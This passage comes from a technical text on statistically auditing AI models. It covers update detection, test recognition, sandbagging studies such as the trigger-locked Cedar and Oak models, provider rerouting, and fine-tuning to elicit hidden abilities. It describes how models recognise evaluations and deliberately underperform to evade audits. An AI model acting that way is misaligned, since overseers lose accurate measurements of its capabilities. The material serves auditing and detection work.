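Ordinary variation between runs can also look like an update. Facchini repeated the audits after five weeks and found that the university gap for one Claude model had risen from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, although the model's name had not changed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. An auditor who runs the original audit twice will know how much variation to expect before attributing a change to an update.

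### Better, worse or unchanged

After an update, people usually want to know whether the model got better, got worse, or stayed about the same. A significance test can't establish that it stayed about the same, so *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) defines a tolerance $\delta$ for what counts as "about the same". Its method, SOLD, gives each prompt a value of 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values over all prompts, $\theta$, is the change in accuracy.

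| Decision | Meaning | Hypotheses to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | $\theta > \delta$ | $\theta \le \delta$ |
| Worsened | $\theta < -\delta$ | $\theta \ge -\delta$ |
| Negligible change | $-\delta \le \theta \le \delta$ | both $\theta \ge \delta$ and $\theta \le -\delta$ |

SOLD runs a betting test for each of the four hypotheses and rejects a hypothesis when its test's wealth reaches $2/\alpha$, or 40 for a 5% error rate. A threshold of 40 is enough, rather than 80, because, whatever the true change is, a wrong decision requires rejecting one of only two true hypotheses. If the model has improved, for example, the wrong decisions are "worsened", which requires rejecting $\theta \ge -\delta$, and "negligible", which requires rejecting $\theta \ge \delta$. Each of these rejections has at most a 2.5% chance.

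Suppose the auditor bets on pairs of attempts on the cyber range, one at each checkpoint, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. If the true rates are 30% and 60%, she needs about 90 pairs to conclude "improved". If both rates are 45%, she needs far more pairs, at least 365, to conclude "negligible".

She can save attempts by giving both versions the same tasks, so that neither gets harder ones by chance. Suppose both versions succeed 50% of the time and the tolerance is 10 points. If the tasks differ, a fixed-sample comparison needs about 428 attempts per version to have an 80% chance of confirming that nothing changed. With the same tasks and Miller's even spread of difficulty, it needs about 285.

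SOLD reduces the number of human labels needed in two ways. First, if both versions give the same final answer to a prompt, their scores on it don't differ, so nobody has to grade it. If the versions disagree on only 2% of prompts, their accuracies can't differ by more than two points, so an audit with a two-point tolerance needs no human labels. Second, for prompts where the answers differ, a language model judge predicts the result, and SOLD corrects those predictions with human labels, using the weighting described in the section on predictions.

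Its main contribution is how it chooses which prompts to label. The usual approach rarely labels prompts on which the judge is confident, and these small selection probabilities limit the bets, as they did for Hsu and Shekhar. The limit is tightest where the judge could be badly wrong. If the judge assigns 99% probability to only the new version being right about a prompt, the predicted value is 0.99, but the actual value could still be −1, which is 1.99 lower. SOLD therefore gives every prompt a selection probability at least proportional to how far its value could fall below the prediction.

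In simulations and on two sets of real questions, EVOUNA and MMLU-Pro, SOLD needed fewer labels in total than every other method tested. The usual approach needed more labels when the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. A more accurate judge is also more confident, so the usual approach almost never checks some prompts, and the limit on bets gets tighter.

Like *CELEUS*, SOLD saves labels, not queries, because it requires both versions' answers to every prompt before it starts. Its conclusion also applies only to those answers. The three-way decision requires neither a judge nor a full set of answers, and any auditor can use it with the simple paired bets above.

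A model's behavior can change while its average stays the same. Facchini found that the older DeepSeek model mainly gave elite founders larger sums, while its successor mainly funded them more often. The difference in funding rates rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, and the difference in amounts among funded founders fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who re-measured only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had nearly disappeared. A re-audit of exploits should likewise report each kind of program separately.

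Small changes can also add up over a series of updates. If a developer accepts twelve monthly updates because each scores within two points of the one before, accuracy can fall by 24 points even if every decision applied the two-point limit correctly. Each update therefore also needs to be compared with the version that passed the original audit.

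## When the model or its provider responds to the audit

A provider that switches hardware or retires a model would usually do so even without an audit. But an audit can also cause changes. The system may learn from the items, the model may recognize a test and behave differently, and the provider may treat the auditor's queries differently from everyone else's. The auditor's interval can then have the coverage she claims and still miss the capability she wanted to measure.

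### A system that learns from the items

Suppose the system keeps notes between attempts, and its chance of cracking the $k$-th program is

$$p_k = 0.6 - 0.3\,e^{-(k-1)/50}$$

The running average starts at 30% and approaches 60%. An audit of 100 queries would report about 47%, and one of 400 queries about 56%. The normal mixture still covers these running averages. But adding queries changes the average as well as narrowing the interval, so the result depends partly on the length of the audit.

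The right success rate to measure depends on how people will use the system. Someone who starts a fresh session for every task gets a 30% success rate, while an attacker who lets the system practise on hundreds of programs gets nearly 60%. To measure the 30% rate, the evaluator has to erase the system's memory after every attempt. To measure performance with a little practice, she can divide her 400 attempts into 20 runs of 20 programs and erase the memory between runs, which gives an expected score of 35%. Answers within a run depend on each other, so she should compute the standard error from the 20 run averages.

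Earlier items can also lower a score. *Propensities Please* (2026) tests models with a system prompt that tells them to underperform covertly on dangerous-capability evaluations. In one version, a note before the question claims that the model has already answered 10 questions correctly, and that models with more than 10 correct answers will have the capability removed. If a model really limited itself to 10 correct answers in 20 questions, it would score 50% in almost every run, whether it could answer 80% or all of them. Repeating the test would not reveal its true ability, but the lack of variation would be suspicious, because the score of a model with a constant 50% chance of success would typically vary by about two questions from run to run.

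### A model that recognizes the test

Suppose a model cracks 60% of programs in ordinary use but only 20% when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80% of the items. Its expected score is

$$0.8\times 20\% + 0.2\times 60\% = 28\%$$

The ordinary interval is 28% ± 4.4 points with 400 queries and 28% ± 0.4 points with 40,000, and both intervals are far below 60%. If the auditor assumes that recognition of the audit affected at most a tenth of the answers and only lowered the score, she can conclude that the average without this effect is at most 10 points above the average under test, a margin that more queries can't reduce.

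In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can recognize tests. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model whether a transcript came from a test. They used up to five wordings of the question per model, chosen to bring out its best performance. The AUC, here the probability that a model rates a test transcript as more test-like than one from real use, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

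These figures overstate how well a model could separate tests from real work. In another part of the study, six models judged whether real conversations with coding agents were tests, and about half of their verdicts were "test". A model that held back whenever it classified a conversation as a test would therefore hold back in much of its ordinary work. However, asking a model whether a conversation is a test may make it more likely to answer "test".

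The study also doesn't measure whether models think about being tested without being asked, or whether they act on what they recognize. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite evidence that some models do think about it unprompted. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs in scheming tests, and Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Neither finding shows that a model lowered its score on a capability test.

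Researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. Most evidence for it in capability tests comes from models that were instructed to underperform or had a reason to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of this research, describes a study in which researchers directly told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly. In another, the model had the goal of advancing mathematics and learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than 50% right. It scored lower than it did without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. These experiments show that models can lower their scores on purpose, but not how often they would do so in an ordinary audit.

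### Why successes prove more than failures

A model's capability here means its chance of success when it tries its best. If it sometimes holds back, its chance of success on each query is still at most its capability. So if its capability is at most 20%, its chance of success never exceeds 20%, and the earlier bets against that limit stay fair at best however the model responds. A rejection therefore still shows that the capability is above 20%. For the same reason, the lower end of a confidence sequence built from such bets is a valid lower limit on capability.

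The upper end has no such protection. If the capability is 60% but the model succeeds only 10% of the time under test, an auditor who bets on failure against "the capability is at least 50%" will accumulate large winnings even though the hypothesis is true. The 299 straight failures that exclude a 1% success rate therefore do so only for the model's behaviour under test.

The successes have to be genuine, but a correct multiple-choice answer may be a guess, and a model may have seen the solution in training or tricked the grader. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues also mention models that cheat by using their knowledge that a task is a test. For a dangerous exploit, the evaluator can usually tell whether the success is genuine by manually checking what the model did.

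More queries improve the chance of catching a model when it fails to hide an ability. If the model still succeeds in 0.5% of attempts while hiding the ability, 400 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. One success proves the model has the ability, but the observed success rate doesn't measure how often the model would succeed if it tried.

### A narrow interval around the wrong number

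If a model's score is deliberately lowered, a stopping rule that saves queries can end the audit early. Suppose a model that could crack half the programs cracks only 10% under test. Wald's test of 20% against 30% returns "below" after about 37 queries and almost never returns "above". A precision rule with a target of ±5 points stops after about 139 queries, instead of the 385 it would need at a 50% rate. Both procedures correctly describe the 10% rate but would mislead someone deciding whether to release the model.

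In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built models whose hidden ability they could check. One team fine-tuned five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a secret trigger, and another team had to find those two. One of the two, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model trained to imitate an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unless the trigger was present.

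| Test | Cedar under test | Cedar with the trigger | The small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 75% | 90% | 61% |
| Intercode CTF (hacking puzzles) | 31% | 58% | 21% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 37% | 45% | 30% |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 44% | 48% | 39% |

With 400 attempts at similar hacking puzzles, the ordinary interval for Cedar would run from about 26% to 36%, far below the 58% it can reach. The interval's assumptions all hold, because Cedar's weights are fixed and its chance of success when tested is constant.

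The searchers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly and were confident in recommending only Cedar for deployment. They also gave a 95% probability that one model was underperforming, when it was actually the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. They had expected more from a model of its apparent size, but a low score alone isn't enough to tell a weak model from a stronger one that is underperforming.

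If a strong model imitated a weak one perfectly, both models would give each answer with the same probability. A bet on one against the other would leave the auditor's wealth unchanged after every query, so she could never tell them apart by querying them under those conditions. Cedar's imitation was imperfect, as its scores show, but the searchers had no record of what its scores should have been.

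Poor imitation can leave traces in multiple-choice tests. A model that knows nothing gets about 25% right with four options. If it gets only 15 of 100 right, it probably knows some of the answers and is avoiding them, since guessing produces a score that low only about 1% of the time. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from tests for patients who fake memory problems. It found that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. A model that always picks option C scores about 25% when the correct option is in a random position, so the below-chance test misses it, but counting how often it picks each letter would catch it. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) proposes such a shift in positions as a warning sign, but notes that a sophisticated model could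 also imitate a normal spread of positions. Neither check helps with the exploit audit, where guessing almost never works and no score can be significantly below chance.

### A provider that reroutes queries

A provider can change the audit result without changing any model by choosing which model answers each query. Suppose the advertised model cracks 60% of programs and a cheaper one cracks 30%. If 30% of the evaluator's queries go to the cheaper model, her expected score is 51%. That score is accurate for customers who get the same mix of models, but too low for customers who always get the advertised one.

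To catch such a provider, the auditor should send queries that look like everyone else's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to do this. It uses prompts from real user conversations and sends each one only once. For every prompt, the auditor collects 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model on her own computer. She scores each answer by how predictable its words are to the trusted copy, and ranks the provider's answer among the 100. If the two models are the same, the ranks over many prompts are spread evenly from lowest to highest. The main comparison was an earlier test from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which sent ten prompts ten times each, a pattern that a provider could notice.

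Zhu and colleagues used 100 queries per test and varied the share of rerouted queries from none to all. Averaged over these shares, the test detected hidden instructions to ignore safety rules 86% to 90% of the time. It detected models compressed to 4 bits per weight 39% to 64% of the time, but models compressed to 8 bits only 5% to 13% of the time. More queries should help detect small differences, as long as the rerouting affects the prompts the auditor sends. The researchers didn't test the method against a provider that knows how it works.

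A provider could also recognize a capability audit's requests to exploit a program, because they don't look like ordinary conversation. It could then serve a different model for those requests and the advertised model for the rank test's prompts. The auditor can avoid this by running the exploit audit on her trusted copy and using the rank test only to check that customers get the same model. This works only if the developer has published the model's weights.

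### Updates that preserve the audited result

After the audit, the provider may want to replace the model without losing its approval. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) examines which replacements would leave an audited property unchanged. Its main example is statistical parity, the gap between two groups in how often a model gives them a favourable decision. The auditor receives a random sample of the old model's decisions, and the provider tells her the family $\mathcal F$ of models it may switch to. She looks for members of $\mathcal F$ whose gap is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the old model's. In weak auditing she has to find one such model, and in strong auditing all of them.

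An update can therefore change many individual decisions, as long as the gap stays about the same. Yan and Zhang's earlier approach required the new model to agree with the old one on the auditor's test cases. Ajarra and Basu argue that this rules out almost any meaningful update.

For a finite family, the number of samples that weak auditing needs is of the order of

$$\frac{18}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{8|\mathcal F|}{\delta}$$

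where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of permitted models and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With a tolerance of 5 points and a 5% failure probability, the formula gives about 86,000 samples for 1,000 permitted models and 136,000 for a million. The auditor has to estimate the gap accurately for every candidate at once, since otherwise she might choose one that looks acceptable only by luck. Estimating the old model's gap to within 5 points would take only about 770 answers per group, so most of the cost comes from vetting updates in advance.

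For infinite families of models, the number of samples needed depends on how many different gaps the models can produce. Suppose each classifier draws a straight line through a chart of age and gender, and is applied to three people, two from one group and one from the other. The classifiers can label these people in eight ways, which produce only five different gaps. The paper's *SP dimension* is the base-2 logarithm of the largest such count, here about 2.3, and the required number of samples grows roughly in proportion to it. If the family's VC dimension (a standard measure of how many patterns a family can fit) is infinite, no number of samples is enough. An auditor who lets the provider make any update therefore can't approve the updates in advance.

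The experiments replaced a simple classifier with a neural network or a random forest on two small datasets. According to the text, the error in the gap stayed below the 0.5-point tolerance, but the errors in the table are 2.3 and 0.8 points with 1,000 samples, so it isn't clear that the method met its target.

Even with enough samples, the auditor has to trust the provider to stay within the announced family. The method is also a poor fit for the exploit audit. Checking a candidate classifier takes milliseconds, but checking three candidate language models with 400 attempts each would cost $240,000. Re-auditing only the version the provider finally chooses would cost $80,000.

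### What the remedies restore and what they leave to trust

| Remedy | What it restores | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting the system between items | Each attempt starts from the same state | That no memory survives on the provider's servers |
| Random order | Early and late items are equally hard on average | Nothing, if she draws the order herself |
| Repeated reference items | No assumption; they can reveal a change | That the model doesn't remember or recognize them |
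| A fixed checkpoint | The same weights answer every query | That the provider uses it for every query and deploys it afterwards |
| Version records in responses | She can analyse each version separately | That the records are true |
| A copy of the weights | Fixed weights, full resets and no rerouting | That customers get the same weights |

A system can still learn when items come in random order, but the learning is easier to see because a rise in the score can't come from easier items at the end. Reference items can help separate the causes. If the system improves only on repeated items, it is probably remembering them, but if it improves equally on new ones, it has learned something general or the provider has updated it. This check is expensive for long tasks. Making 50 reference attempts at the start and 50 at the end would cost $20,000 and give an 80% chance of detecting a change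 only if it was about 28 points or more.

Version records require almost no resources, but they may be inaccurate because the auditor relies on the provider to write them. Facchini's study and the hourly survey in the last section both found signs that models had changed while their names stayed the same. A digital signature would make it harder for a provider to deny its claims later, but it wouldn't prove which weights produced an answer.

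None of these remedies by itself corrects a deliberately lowered score. Even a copy of the weights can do so only if the auditor does more with it than run the same test. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, which allows only queries, from white-box access, which also lets auditors inspect a model's internal activity and fine-tune it. They recommend fine-tuning to search for dormant capabilities. A developer worried about theft can let auditors run any procedure on the model without copying the weights, though the auditors then depend on the developer's computers.

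In the auditing game, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of each task restored Cedar's full performance. With 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, the searchers identified Cedar, though they still classified only two of the five models correctly. A later analysis showed that training on a demonstration of the hacking task would have raised the score of the other underperforming model, Oak, by about 35 points. Oak's secret trigger raised its score by only 13 points, so the gain from training was a poor measure of how much Oak had been underperforming. Training also raised an honest model's GPQA score by 10 points. Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a trigger may be easier to unlock than models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals.

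Fine-tuning also changes what the audit estimates, from what the model does as served to what it can do after a little training. That is the right quantity if attackers can train the model, but it may overstate the risk if they can only send queries. The searchers trained each model for many rounds and kept the round with the best score on the evaluation, which biases that score upwards. An auditor who does the same should measure the chosen version again on fresh items. She can then use the lower end of the new interval as a lower bound on what the model can do after training, but a low score doesn't rule out an ability that the training failed to bring out.
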